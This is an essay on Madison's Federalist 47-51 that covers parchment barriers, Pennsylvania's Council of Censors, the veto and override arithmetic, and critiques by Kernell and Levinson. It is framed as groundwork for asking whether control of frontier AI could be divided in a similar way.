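# Madison's separation of powers: rival offices within one constitution, and whether control of AI could be divided the same way

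## The problem of keeping divided power divided

The separation of powers assigns making, executing and judging law to different offices held by different people. It is usually combined with checks and balances, powers that let one branch block or undo the acts of another. The United States Constitution of 1787 combines the two. Congress makes law, the President executes it and the courts judge cases under it. But the President can veto a bill, two thirds of each house can override the veto, and Congress can impeach and remove the President.

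Many of the reasons that people still give for this arrangement come from a set of newspaper essays. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the eighty-five pieces of *The Federalist Papers* in 1787 and 1788, under the pen name "Publius", to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the new constitution. Madison, a Virginian who had sat in the convention that drafted it, gave numbers 47 to 51 to the separation of powers, and above all to a practical question: once a constitution has divided power, what keeps it divided? (Hamilton also claimed number 50, but the essays' modern editors think Madison wrote it, and most scholars give him number 49 as well.)

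### What the maxim forbids

Opponents of the draft constitution complained that it blended legislative, executive and judicial power, and so broke a maxim nearly everyone accepted, that the three should be kept separate. Madison (1788) accepted it too. In *The Federalist 47*, he called the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held them, and whether the holders had inherited their positions, appointed themselves or been elected. But he thought his opponents had misread the maxim.

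The source of the separation of powers was the French political philosopher Montesquieu. In *Of the Constitution of England*, a chapter of his *Spirit of Laws* (1748), he defined political liberty as the peace of mind of a person who need not be afraid of another. He argued that a body that both makes and executes the laws may make tyrannical laws to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over the lives of the people before him, and a judge who also holds executive power can behave like an oppressor.

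Madison argued that these reasons apply only where the same person or body holds all of two powers. He also pointed to the constitution of England, which Montesquieu had taken as his model of liberty. There the king could veto any bill and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament was the final court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could not have meant that the branches should have no part in each other's work.

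That is an inference from an example, and Montesquieu's chapter contains more direct support, which Madison did not quote. Montesquieu distinguished a power of resolving, the right to make or amend a rule, from a power of rejecting, the right to annul what someone else has resolved. He wanted the executive to have the power of rejecting over legislation, because otherwise the legislature would soon strip it of its authority. He did not want the legislature to have an equal check on the executive. It could examine afterwards how the executive had carried out the laws, but could not stop it from acting. *The Classic Concept*, a book chapter on the American system, also finds support in Montesquieu for a veto and for impeachment. It contrasts the American system with a "pure" separation, in which each branch keeps strictly to its own function and shares no members with the others.

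Montesquieu also saw that offices can be separate in name only. In Venice one council made the laws, another carried them out and a third judged cases, but all their members came from the same nobility, which in his view made them "almost one and the same power".

Madison then went through the constitutions of eleven of the thirteen states, leaving out Connecticut and Rhode Island because theirs were older than the Revolution. He found none that kept the branches wholly apart. In New Jersey, the legislature appointed the governor, who also presided over one of its houses and sat on the court of appeals. Virginia's drafters wrote that the three departments should be separate and distinct, but let the legislature choose the governor, his council and the principal executive and judicial officers. These examples were enough to answer the complaint about blending. Madison also found a worse fault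 in the state constitutions. None made adequate provision for maintaining in practice the separation it set out on paper.

### Why written limits fail

Madison (1788) wrote in *The Federalist 48* that power "is of an encroaching nature" and that each branch therefore needs some practical security against the others. Most drafters of the state constitutions had relied on boundaries marked in the text, which he called "parchment barriers". A parchment barrier is a written limit that no one has both the power and the motive to enforce.

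Madison expected the legislature to be the branch that encroached on the others. Americans had learned to fear a king, and he thought that fear sensible where a hereditary monarch holds large powers. But in a representative republic, the executive has a short term and a narrow job, while the assembly believes the people support it. The assembly is large enough to feel a crowd's passions but small enough to act on them. Its powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure, and it is often unclear whether a bill goes beyond lawmaking at all. People would notice overreach by an executive or a court sooner. The legislature also controls public money and, to a degree that varied from state to state, the pay of everyone in the other two branches.

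One of Madison's two examples was Virginia. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who had written that all the powers of government ended up with the assembly and that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". Jefferson explained that the governor and judges depended on the assembly for their living, and some of them for their continued tenure, so they were unlikely to resist it. If they did, the assembly could pass its decision as an act, which bound them. Virginia had different people in the different offices, as its constitution required, but the people outside the legislature could not safely refuse it.

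Pennsylvania had gone further than Virginia in trying to police its constitution. According to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, the state put power in a single-chamber legislature with one-year terms and gave administration to a Supreme Executive Council of twelve. Every seven years voters were to elect a Council of Censors, which would spend a year reviewing the government and censure acts that violated the constitution. Only the censors could start the process of amending it.

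Pennsylvania's Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784, and Madison drew his list of breaches from its journals. The legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public to consider. It had violated the right to trial by jury and taken over executive powers. It had changed the judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed, and it had decided cases that belonged to the courts.

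Madison relied on a small sample of two states that he chose himself, and Jefferson had held one of the offices whose weakness he was describing. The Pennsylvania evidence is better, because the censors belonged to two hostile parties and both accepted most of the facts. Madison admitted that the war with Britain explained some of the breaches and that Pennsylvania's executive had often broken the constitution, but he attributed most of the executive's violations to the war or to the wishes of the legislature. He added that an executive of twelve behaves much like an assembly, since no single member has to answer for what the whole body does.

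### Appeals to the people and the Council of Censors

If the branches cannot be trusted to respect the boundaries between their powers, the people who granted those powers might judge between them. Jefferson had proposed this for Virginia. Whenever two of the three branches agreed, each by two thirds of its members, they could call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 49*, thought there was "great force" in the reasoning, because the branches are equals under the constitution and none has a better right than the others to say where the boundaries lie. He wanted appeals to the people to remain possible on great and extraordinary occasions, but objected to them as the ordinary way of keeping the branches within their boundaries.

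Madison first objected to the voting rule. An offending legislature would not vote for a convention, so both other branches would have to, and the legislature could prevent that by winning over a third of the members of either. He did not press this objection because a different voting rule might fix the problem.

He then argued that every appeal implies some defect in the government, and that frequent appeals would wear away the respect that a government gains with age. People hold an opinion more firmly when they know that many others have long shared it. A nation of philosophers would not need this support, he said, but no one should expect such a nation. He worried more that appeals would stir up public passion. Americans had written their state constitutions during a war, when common danger restrained party spirit, and that restraint would be missing in ordinary times.

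Madison's greatest objection was that the contest would be unfair. The executive and the judges would usually be the ones to appeal, since they would usually be the victims, and they are few and known to few voters. Legislators are many and live among the people, with relatives and friends in every district. The popularity that had won them their seats would also win them seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct. The odds would be more even if the legislature's offence were flagrant or the executive were a popular favourite, but the decision would still follow party and personality. "The passions therefore not the reason, of the public, would sit in judgment", Madison wrote.

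Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 50* that reviews at fixed dates would fail at any interval, even though no injured party has to start them. If reviews come close together, the measures under review are recent and people are still quarrelling over them. If they are ten or twenty years apart, the prospect of a distant censure will hardly deter an assembly bent on some favourite object, and by the time the reviewers meet, the abuse will have done its damage or become too well established to remove.

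Madison's test case was the Council of Censors, and some of his claims about it can be checked against its minutes (1783–84). The city of Philadelphia and twelve counties each elected two censors, twenty-six in all. On 2 January 1784 the council voted 12 to 10 that parts of the state constitution were "materially defective" and had to be amended. Calling a convention took two thirds of all the censors elected, or eighteen votes, so the majority was too small to call one, but it drafted amendments anyway.

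The majority's diagnosis was close to the one Madison would publish four years later. The majority argued that a single unchecked house could enact tyrannical laws and seize the powers of the executive and the courts, leaving the people no remedy short of revolution. If the judges refused to obey an unconstitutional law, the same house could remove them. The majority therefore proposed two legislative houses, a governor with a veto that two thirds of both houses could override, and judges with fixed salaries who would serve during good behaviour. It also proposed deleting section 47 of the constitution, which provided for the censors.

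Nine members signed a dissent. They said the whole proceeding violated section 47, and they defended periodic review, arguing that free constitutions had perished because they had no means of returning to first principles. Without a legal method, they wrote, the people could only appeal to arms. In an address to the public, the majority complained that a minority representing less than a third of the people was binding the rest, and asked whether these men could not bear to hear fault found with a constitution they had helped to write.

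Madison reported that the same names stood on opposite sides of every question, however minor or unrelated. He took this as a sign of passion, since people who reason coolly about many separate questions will disagree in different combinations. The minutes of this first session nearly bear out his report. On 19 January the same twelve members voted for each paragraph of the committee's report and the same nine voted against. Two days later those twelve carried the address to the public against the same nine and one more, though another resolution that day passed by 13 to 9. But these votes support his inference less strongly than he suggested, because they all concerned whether to replace the constitution, and a steady disagreement about that would produce the same split.

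Madison's point about who the censors were is harder to answer. Two had been vice-presidents of the state, and the essay's modern editors count fourteen former assemblymen. Many were reviewing measures they had supported or opposed in office. He thought excluding former officeholders would not have helped much, because the seats would have gone to less able men from the same parties. He also knew of no case in which the censors' rulings had changed what the legislature did, and he believed that on one occasion the legislature had rejected the council's reading of the constitution and won.

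Leonard Levy (1986), in *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, judged that the state's council of censors was so divided that it did nothing. It never met again, and Pennsylvania adopted a new constitution in 1790. But Vermont, not yet a state, had copied the institution in 1777 and kept it until 1869. Its long survival there does not show whether it restrained the legislature.

### Rival forces or binding rules

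Madison had now rejected written boundaries with no one to defend them, and outside judges who arrive late and belong to the parties in dispute. That left two broad ways to limit power. He could set powerful people against each other and let their strength balance, or bind them by rules they were not free to change.

Countervailing power restrains another power by opposing it, whether or not any law provides for it. Montesquieu, for example, thought Holland was safer than Venice from an army turning on the assembly that commanded it, because the Dutch could drown or starve troops that revolted. That protection depends on water and food supplies and would work without any statute.

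A constitutional constraint is a limit on power set by a higher law that the power-holder cannot change alone. For example, Pennsylvania's constitution required judges' salaries to be fixed, and the assembly had no authority to amend that rule because amendments had to begin with the Council of Censors. The assembly varied the salaries anyway, so the rule was a parchment barrier, a written limit that did not restrain the assembly in practice.

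Non-domination is an idea of freedom from the republican tradition in political thought. It holds that a person is free when no one can interfere with them at will and without check. The subject of a kindly despot is therefore unfree, because only the despot's good temper protects him. Madison's definition of tyranny is similar, since it depends on which powers a ruler holds, not on how gently the ruler uses them. Countervailing power and constitutional constraint are both means to non-domination, and a design that relies on either can fail to achieve it.

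In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed keeping power divided through the "interior structure" of the government, with "opposite and rival interests" among officials who all serve under the same constitution.

Some people now ask whether control of artificial intelligence could be divided in the same way. Discussing this requires four terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company that made it or by outside customers and governments.

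## How Federalist 51 gives each office the power and the motive to resist

Madison published *The Federalist 51* in New York's *Independent Journal* on 6 February 1788. Hamilton also claimed the essay, but its modern editors think the internal evidence points to Madison. Madison wanted each office to have a will of its own, a legal power to defend itself, and a holder who would personally lose something if the office lost its powers.

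### Separate appointment and separate pay

Madison argued that each office should have a will of its own, so the people in the other offices should have as little say as possible in who holds it. An official appointed by the legislature who wants to keep the post has reason to please the legislature. Applied strictly, the principle would have voters choose the legislators, the executive and the judges through entirely separate channels. Madison suspected that this would be less difficult than it sounded, but conceded that it would bring some trouble and expense, and he allowed departures from the principle.

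Madison defended one departure in detail, the choice of judges. He argued that judges need unusual qualifications, so the first aim should be to find people who have them. They also hold their posts permanently, which he thought would soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. This second reason applies well beyond courts, because an appointment does most harm to independence when the appointer can later renew it or take it away.

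Salaries raise the same problem. If the legislature controlled the pay of the executive and the judges, Madison wrote, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". Virginia's governor and judges had been in that position. Under the Constitution, Congress cannot change a president's pay during the term or cut a judge's pay while the judge serves. It can raise a judge's pay, which makes sense because a judge may sit for decades while prices change.

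The Constitution came fairly close to separate channels of appointment. Voters in districts elected representatives, state legislatures elected senators (until the Seventeenth Amendment gave voters that choice in 1913), and electors from each state chose the president. No member of Congress can serve as an elector, or hold an executive or judicial post while sitting in Congress. But the branches still help choose some of each other's members. The president nominates judges and the Senate confirms them, and the House picks the president if no candidate wins a majority of the electors.

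Bednar (2002), in *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government*, points out that separate elections also make it less risky for a representative to expose executive wrongdoing. In a parliamentary system, a member who exposes the government may lose her own seat when voters punish her party. Where voters choose the branches separately, they can reject a president and keep their representative. This benefit shrinks if voters judge every candidate by party.

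### Means and motive

Independent officials are free to resist the other departments, but independence alone doesn't give them the means to do so. Madison wrote that the "great security" is to give the people who run a branch both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to fight back when another branch encroaches on it.

The means Madison describes are legal powers to stop or undo what another branch does. A veto, for example, works only because everyone treats a vetoed bill as not being law. Madison added that the defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack", so a branch with a stronger rival needs a stronger defence.

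His account of motive is the best-known part of the essay: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The interest of the person who holds an office has to depend on the legal rights of the office. Suppose Congress passes a bill that moves the power to dismiss Treasury officials from the president to one of its own committees. Even a president with no interest in constitutional theory would lose influence and still be blamed when the Treasury did badly. A president who fought the bill for these private reasons would also be defending the boundary between the branches. Madison thought people already used this method in ordinary affairs, wherever they arrange lesser offices to check one another. He gave no example, but one would be a business that has one clerk approve payments and another make them.

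He defended this low view of officials by arguing that if men were angels, they would need no government, and if angels governed men, the government would need no controls. Since neither is true, a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. Madison considered elections the primary control, and rivalry between offices one of the "auxiliary precautions" for when elections are not enough.

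A constitution can grant officials power more directly than it can give them a motive to defend it. An official's private interest may well lie in giving power away. A legislator who leaves a contentious decision to the president avoids blame, and one who hopes for a post in the administration wants to please the president. The Constitution limits the second temptation by barring members of Congress, during the term for which they were elected, from any civil office that was created, or whose pay was raised, in that term. Madison did not discuss other ways ambition might lead officials to surrender power, such as through loyalty to a party.

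Thomas, in *James Madison and the Logic of Republican Government*, describes another reason for the branches to disagree. Each represents the people grouped differently and over a different length of time. A representative answers to one district every two years, a senator to a whole state every six, and a president to the country every four. Judges, who serve for life, are further from the voters than any of them. These differences will produce many quarrels over policy, but they don't ensure that officials will defend their offices. A president who likes what a bill does may sign it even though it weakens the presidency. Madison's mechanism needs officials who care about the powers of their office even when they agree with a measure that would reduce those powers.

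### A divided legislature and a qualified veto

Madison said that the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic. Rather than try to make the branches equal, he proposed dividing the legislature into two houses, elected by different people in different ways and connected as little as their shared work allows. A bill to strip the executive of its powers would then have to pass two houses whose members answer to different people.

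Madison thought the weaker executive needed strengthening. He doubted that an absolute veto, such as the British king had, would be safe or sufficient, even though it seemed the natural defense. An executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might use it treacherously on extraordinary ones. He suggested a "qualified connection" between the executive and the weaker house of the legislature, so that this house would support the executive's rights without becoming too detached from those of its own branch. The Constitution's veto fits that description, because a president with the support of more than a third of the Senate can block a bill even if everyone else in Congress favors it.

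The rule that lets a large majority override a veto had a precedent in New York. Under the state's 1777 constitution, the governor and senior judges sat on a Council of Revision that could reject a bill, and two thirds of the legislature could then pass it anyway. Madison praised the council in a letter of 1785, as Bednar shows, and wanted one for the nation. He thought judges would add "wisdom and weight" to the executive's judgement. Some delegates to the 1787 convention objected that a judge who reviews bills is taking part in legislation. The convention rejected the council and gave the veto to the president alone.

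*Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model*, an essay that defends Madison against his twentieth-century critics, calls this a policy of weakening the strong and strengthening the weak. It objects to the usual name, "checks and balances", for leading people to believe that the framers wanted three equal branches. If the essay is right, equality is the wrong standard for judging the design, because a weak branch is safe enough if it can keep its own powers.

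### The checks in the Constitution and the votes they need

The main checks, and the votes that each requires today, are these:

| Check | Who uses it | Vote needed | Votes needed if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of a bill | President | None | President alone |
| Override of a veto | Both houses | Two thirds of each | 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators |
| Grant of public money | Both houses, by an ordinary law | Majority of each | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
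| Confirmation of judges and senior officials | Senate | Majority | 51 senators |
| Consent to a treaty | Senate | Two thirds of those present | 67 senators |
| Impeachment (formal accusation) | House | Majority | 218 representatives |
| Conviction and removal | Senate | Two thirds of those present | 67 senators |
| Refusal to apply an unconstitutional law | Courts | Majority of the judges hearing the case | 5 of 9 Supreme Court justices |

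The vice-president can break a tie in the Senate, so 50 senators are sometimes enough where the table gives 51. The Senate's own rules also usually require 60 votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. (*The Classic Concept* applies the two-thirds rule to the confirmation of judges as well, but that rule covers treaties, and a simple majority confirms a judge.)

A president needs the support of just over a third of one house, 146 representatives or 34 senators, to sustain a veto. Thirty-four senators are about 6 per cent of the 535 members of Congress, yet with the president they can stop any bill. The same 34 can defeat a treaty or acquit an impeached president, but they cannot pass anything.

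Checks that work by refusal are easier to use than checks that need action. The Constitution bars anyone from drawing money out of the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that grants money for a purpose, and it limits each grant for the army to two years. A president who wants a new programme must persuade both houses, either of which can stop it by doing nothing. Impeachment is much harder to use. The House must vote to accuse the president, and then 67 senators must agree to convict, so just over a third of the Senate can protect a president who has abused the office, as well as one whose rivals want him out for bad reasons.

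The power to refuse also applies to appointments. The president nominates judges and senior officials, and the Senate can reject them but cannot name its own candidates. Congress may let the president, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officials without the Senate's approval.

The Constitution never explicitly mentions judicial review, the power of courts to refuse to apply unconstitutional laws. The Supreme Court claimed this power in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), a suit over a judicial commission that Madison, by then secretary of state, had not delivered. It held that the statute the suit relied on gave the Court jurisdiction that the Constitution did not allow. According to Bednar, Madison had never been a strong advocate of judicial review. He was wary of giving such power to a body so far removed from the people, and he doubted that judges were strong enough to stand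 up to the other two branches. Bednar thinks admirers of Madison's scheme undervalue what the courts can do to keep the system stable.

### How the threat of a veto changes a bill

The veto power can have an effect even if the president never uses it. Suppose Congress and the president disagree about the navy's yearly budget, which is now 20. Most members of both houses want 80, and the president wants 40. Each side prefers whichever figure is closer to its ideal, and if no new law passes, the budget stays at 20.

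Without a presidential veto, Congress would pass a budget of 80. The president's ideal is 40, and if he vetoes a bill, the budget stays at 20. He will therefore accept any budget up to 60, which is as far from his ideal as 20 is, but he would veto 80. If Congress knows this, it passes 60, or 59 to make sure he signs. The veto lowers the budget by 20, even though the official record shows only a bill that Congress passed and the president signed.

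The two-thirds rule weakens this effect. Suppose the 100 senators are ranked from the one who wants the largest navy to the one who wants the smallest, and the 67th wants a budget of 45. That is 25 above the present budget of 20, so the 67th senator prefers any increase up to 70 to the present budget. The 66 senators ranked higher also prefer 70 to 20. If at least 290 representatives agree, Congress can pass 70 over the president's objection, and the threat of a veto lowers the figure Congress passes by only 10. If the 67th senator wanted 35, Congress could override a veto only on figures up to 50, so it would do better to pass the 60 that the president will sign.

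The result also depends on the existing budget. If it were 0, the president would accept any budget up to 80, and his veto would change nothing. If it were already 40, he would veto any change.

That last case matters most for Madison's purpose. If the quantity at stake is the number of executive offices moved from the president's control to that of Congress, instead of the navy budget, then the present number is 0, which is also what the president wants. He will veto any bill that would raise it, so Congress can take an office from him only if two thirds of each house want to. The veto is therefore strongest when the president uses it to protect powers he already has.

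The example assumes that Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, makes one offer, and has nothing else to trade. In practice, vetoes happen when Congress guesses wrong, or when its leaders want voters to see the president blocking a popular bill. So the number of vetoes is a poor measure of how much the veto power affects legislation.

### Why the branches have to share some powers

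Under the complete separation that Madison's opponents wanted, Congress alone would have made the laws. It could have passed a law abolishing half of the president's offices, and the president could only have obeyed it or broken it. The veto gives the president a lawful way to refuse by giving him a small part in legislation. Bednar names two ingredients in Madison's theory, independence and partly overlapping powers. The University of Utah's *51st Federalist*, a set of course notes, quotes an older scholar as saying that the Constitution provides a separation and not a disconnection.

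Each branch's power over another's work is mostly a right to block it, which Montesquieu called the power of rejecting. The president cannot rewrite or enact a bill, and Congress can withhold money but cannot spend it, so neither takes over the other's function.

Rights of refusal stop good measures as easily as bad ones, and *The Classic Concept* counts conflict and policy gridlock among the weaknesses of the separation of powers. Bednar instead sees gridlock as evidence that the design is working according to theory, because no single interest has overwhelmed the rest. Which reading is fairer depends on whether leaving things as they are would be worse than letting one side have its way.

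A right of refusal also leaves a gap, because it restrains only acts that need someone else's consent. If a president orders something that existing law permits and existing money covers, Congress must either wait for the money to run out and refuse more, or pass a new law over his veto. The two-year limit on army funding narrows this gap for military action, which the framers had most reason to fear.

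### Three questions for any divided authority

Madison wrote about legislatures, kings and judges, but his reasoning applies wherever people divide a power so that no one can take all of it. It gives three conditions, which can be put as questions about each of the offices:

- Independence: can the holders of a rival office choose, pay, reappoint or dismiss the person who holds this one? If they can, this person resists them at the risk of a job or an income.
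- Means: does the office have a power of its own to stop or undo the acts by which a rival would take over its functions, and is that power strong enough for the rival it faces?
- Motive: would the person who holds the office personally lose something by letting the rival succeed, and lose more than that person would gain by going along?

An arrangement has to give each office independence, the means to resist, and a motive to do so. Venice's councils failed on independence. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors failed on means, because it could not block a law, and on motive, because many members were judging their own measures. A company's auditor has a means of resistance, since investors take notice when an auditor refuses to approve the accounts. But if the managers choose the auditor and decide each year whether to renew the contract, the auditor depends on the people it is supposed to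 check, as Virginia's judges depended on the legislature.

An arrangement does not have to satisfy these questions perfectly. Madison accepted that the Senate would have a say in choosing judges, because permanent tenure made up for it. The questions also leave out a fourth condition, that all the rivals act under common rules. Without such rules, no one would have to obey a veto.

Motive is the hardest of the three to check. Anyone can read a constitution to see who appoints whom and what each office may block, but an official's incentives depend on careers, reputations and voters, and they can change while the text stays the same.

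### Two governments and many interests

Madison closed the essay with two more protections specific to America. The first was that the people divided power between the states and the nation, and each government then divided its share among branches. He called this a "double security" because the two levels of government would control each other while each also controlled itself.

Madison elsewhere argued that the nation had little reason to encroach on the states. He told the convention that Connecticut's legislature had never tried to plunder the towns represented in it. Bednar is less confident, arguing that the national branches sometimes have an incentive to put aside their quarrels and join in competing with the states. When that happens, the rivalry inside the national government gives the states no protection, so the two securities are less separate than Madison's phrase suggests.

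His other protection was against one part of society oppressing another. Madison wanted a society with so many groups and interests that a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose. He preferred this to a ruler who does not depend on society, such as a hereditary king, because such a ruler might side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. He thought having many interests was the best protection for rights in general, just as having many sects was for religious freedom, and a large country would have more of both. He predicted that if little Rhode Island were on its own, majorities there would abuse their power so often that the abusers themselves would soon call for a ruler independent of the people.

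Madison had made this argument at greater length in *The Federalist 10*, in November 1787. That essay defines a faction as a group that acts together against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. A large republic makes it harder for a faction to become a majority. It also passes public opinion through elected representatives, who Madison hoped would have better judgement than the people themselves.

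### Did Madison believe it?

The political scientist Samuel Kernell argued in a 2003 chapter, "The True Principles of Republican Government", that Federalist 10 and Federalist 51 do not fit together. In his view, Federalist 10 contains Madison's own theory of politics, while Federalist 51 was campaign rhetoric for readers worried about the blending of powers. If he is right, generations of readers have mistaken Federalist 51 for Madison's considered theory.

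There is a real tension between the essays. In Federalist 10, Madison relied on ordinary voting to defeat a faction that is smaller than a majority. If a large republic also makes unjust majorities rare, a government should be able to act on what its majorities decide. But every additional check gives a minority another chance to block them. The seventeen least populous states had less than 8 per cent of the population at the 2020 census, and they elect 34 senators, which is enough to sustain a veto. (They would still need a president willing to cast it.)

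Earlier critics had made a similar point. The political scientist James MacGregor Burns asked why Madison wanted checks inside the government at all if the variety of interests already protected minorities. Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, thought Madison exaggerated how well officials could check each other and underrated the checks that exist in any society with many groups. *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model* replies that a large republic, with its many interests, protects citizens from a majority of their fellow citizens, while the separation of powers protects them from the people who govern. A society full of competing interests could still have a government that makes, executes and judges the law as it pleases.

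Federalist 51 supports this reply, because Madison distinguishes there between guarding society against its rulers and guarding one part of society against another. Thomas goes further and says that the separation of powers rests on the large republic, since the branches represent its different interests. These replies explain why Madison could want both protections, but the tension remains, because a veto that stops an oppressive government will also stop a majority with a just cause.

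Whether Madison was sincere is a separate question, and some of the evidence favours Kernell. The Virginia Plan, which opened the convention's work and which historians widely attribute to Madison, had the lower house choose the upper, and the two together choose the other branches. That is nearly the reverse of the independence he recommended nine months later. He also left the convention disappointed. *Madison and the Constitution* (2021), a reply to the legal scholar Sanford Levinson, notes that he failed to get a national veto over state laws, a Senate in proportion to population or the Council of Revision. Before the convention ended, he was predicting that the new government would fail in its main purposes. Attacks on the Constitution then convinced him that it was the best he could expect, and he became one of its leading advocates.

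But Madison had defended checks between branches when he had no campaign to win. In his letter of 1785, Bednar notes, he wanted a branch to have a remedy when it believed another had exceeded its powers, and he called Virginia's senate, bad as it was, a useful "bitt in the mouth" of the lower house. According to his notes of the convention, which met behind closed doors, he told the delegates on 21 July 1787 that boundaries on paper were not enough and would need the support of a balance of powers and interests. In October 1788, after New York and Virginia had both ratified, he commented on a draft constitution for Virginia and still proposed giving the executive and the judges a veto. Two thirds of the legislature could override an objection from one of these branches, and three quarters could override an objection from both.

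So the charge of campaign rhetoric does not hold for the essay's core idea, that each branch needs a power to defend itself. Madison's willingness to change the details also has a simpler explanation than insincerity. The National Constitution Center's *James Madison and the Judicial Power* describes his approach to the separation of powers as "never rigid or doctrinaire". Ferejohn (2003), in *Madisonian Separation of Powers*, a chapter in the same volume as Kernell's, treats the Federalist essays as provisional ideas that Madison expected to adjust with experience, so long as the people remained sovereign.

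Kernell's doubts apply more strongly to what Madison wrote about appointment. Bednar finds that Madison came to appreciate more over time how hard independence is to secure, and that he supported separate elections much more strongly after the convention than he had in the Virginia Plan. By 1788 Madison had long believed that each branch needed a defence, but he had only recently begun to insist that the branches should not choose each other's members.

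## Why the rivalry needs rules and the rules need rivals

Madison's design depends on common rules as well as ambitious officials, because a veto stops a bill only if everyone accepts the veto as binding. Many arrangements have only one of the two, and their failures help explain why he combined them.

### Rivals without common rules

Sovereign states are close to being rivals without common rules. They sign treaties, but no authority above them can make a strong state keep one. According to balance-of-power theory, states stay independent because whenever one grows too strong, the others arm themselves or form alliances.

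The theory describes some periods well, but a balance of power does not guarantee that any particular state will survive. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared that another would grow at its expense, so they agreed that each would take part of Poland. By 1795 they had taken all of it, and the balance among the three was intact. A balance can also collapse. In ancient China, the state of Qin divided the states allied against it and then conquered its last six rivals in about ten years, ending in 221 BC.

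Hamilton thought a balance could work inside a country. Chafetz (2011), in *Multiplicity in Federalism and the Separation of Powers*, quotes his remark in Federalist 28 that power is "almost always the rival of power". Hamilton expected the national and state governments to check each other, with the people able to support either side. Chafetz points out that the two governments must be roughly equally strong, or the people's support would make no difference. The boundary between them must also stay somewhat unsettled, or they would have nothing to contest. A constitution can assign powers with rough equality in mind, but nothing keeps independent states roughly equal.

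The economist John Kenneth Galbraith found a similar rivalry in markets. By the time he published *American Capitalism* (1952), a few large firms dominated many American industries, and economists worried that competition among sellers no longer held prices down. Galbraith argued that strong suppliers and buyers had come to restrain these firms, and he called this countervailing power. Steel companies faced a large steelworkers' union, and manufacturers faced retail chains large enough to take their business elsewhere. Sears, Roebuck bought tyres from Goodyear far below the usual price and sold them cheaply to motorists.

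The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why a powerful buyer would pass its savings on to consumers instead of keeping them. Galbraith saw that the two sides might stop opposing each other. When demand is strong, an employer can grant a union's wage claim and raise prices, and both gain at the customer's expense. He also thought countervailing power sometimes needed the law's help. American unions grew rapidly after a 1935 statute obliged employers to bargain with them, and Galbraith considered it a major task of government to help the weaker side organise.

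Poland and the customer were in the same position, because others could make a valid bargain without them. A constitution can keep such bargains from taking effect. If a president and a majority of the House agree on a bill that would ruin the small states, it still can't become law without the Senate, where those states have as many votes as the large ones.

### Rules without rivals

Thomas Hobbes doubted that law could bind a supreme ruler. He argued that a ruler who can repeal any law that troubles him is already free of it, because "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Levinson (2011) takes this doubt seriously in *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article on why powerful people obey constitutions. He asks what could hold a political community to its own rules, as ropes and a mast held Ulysses when he heard the Sirens.

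*Law for States* (2008), an article by Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson, observes that Americans who defend national sovereignty distrust international law for interfering with self-government, although constitutional law also stops a sovereign people from governing as it sees fit. The two kinds of law also share a practical weakness, since no police force stands above a government to make it obey them.

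Madison made the same point about a bill of rights. In a letter to Jefferson in October 1788, which Levinson quotes, he said that real power in America lay with the majority of the community. He added that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written ban would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment. Roger Sherman, a delegate from Connecticut, said that no bill of rights had ever bound the supreme power for longer than a honeymoon, unless the rulers had an interest in keeping it.

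Lawyers usually answer that the courts will enforce the constitution. Levinson replies that this only raises the same question about the courts. Judges have no troops, so someone still has to explain why people with money and guns obey them, and why judges would want to stand up to a popular president.

### How the offices and the constitution support each other

In Madison's design, the rules create the rivals, who then enforce the rules. As Levinson puts it, constitutional law has to constitute political actors before it can constrain them. The Constitution creates the office of president, sets out how the country fills it and gives the president a veto. Anyone who ignores these rules takes something from the president, who then has a reason to object and a legal means of doing so.

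The convention of 1787 combined rules and rivals in a similar way to deal with state laws that conflicted with national ones. Madison wanted Congress to have a veto over state laws. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts said this power might let Congress enslave the states, and the delegates rejected it. They adopted the Supremacy Clause, which makes national law prevail over state law and requires state judges to apply it. Gouverneur Morris, who opposed the veto, had argued that judges would set bad state laws aside and that Congress could override those laws by statute if the judges failed to. The delegates had therefore chosen a written rule that both judges and Congress could defend. Chafetz criticises the historian Alison LaCroix for treating their choice as a decision to leave the matter to the courts.

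The reasoning looks circular. The president can defend the rules because he has a veto, and he has a veto because people follow the rules. Such an arrangement can still last. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects other people to accept it, and they accept it for the same reason. But this explains only how the arrangement lasts while everyone expects it to, and those expectations can change, as they do when people stop accepting a currency.

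Levinson names two conditions that Madison's design has to meet. The people who hold power under the constitution must have interests that lead them to support it, which he calls incentive compatibility. The arrangements that give them power must also be hard to change or ignore, which he calls institutional stability. He thinks Madison explained neither. On the first, Levinson sees no reliable link between an official's ambition and the power of the official's institution, since politicians usually advance by getting things done for their voters. (With Richard Pildes, he has argued that party loyalty often matters more than loyalty to a branch.)

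The second condition raises a deeper problem. Madison expected a rule that forbids an outcome, such as a ban on suspending habeas corpus, to give way when a majority wanted that outcome, yet he assumed that rules about who decides would last. A majority that can ignore the first kind of rule could presumably also abolish the Senate.

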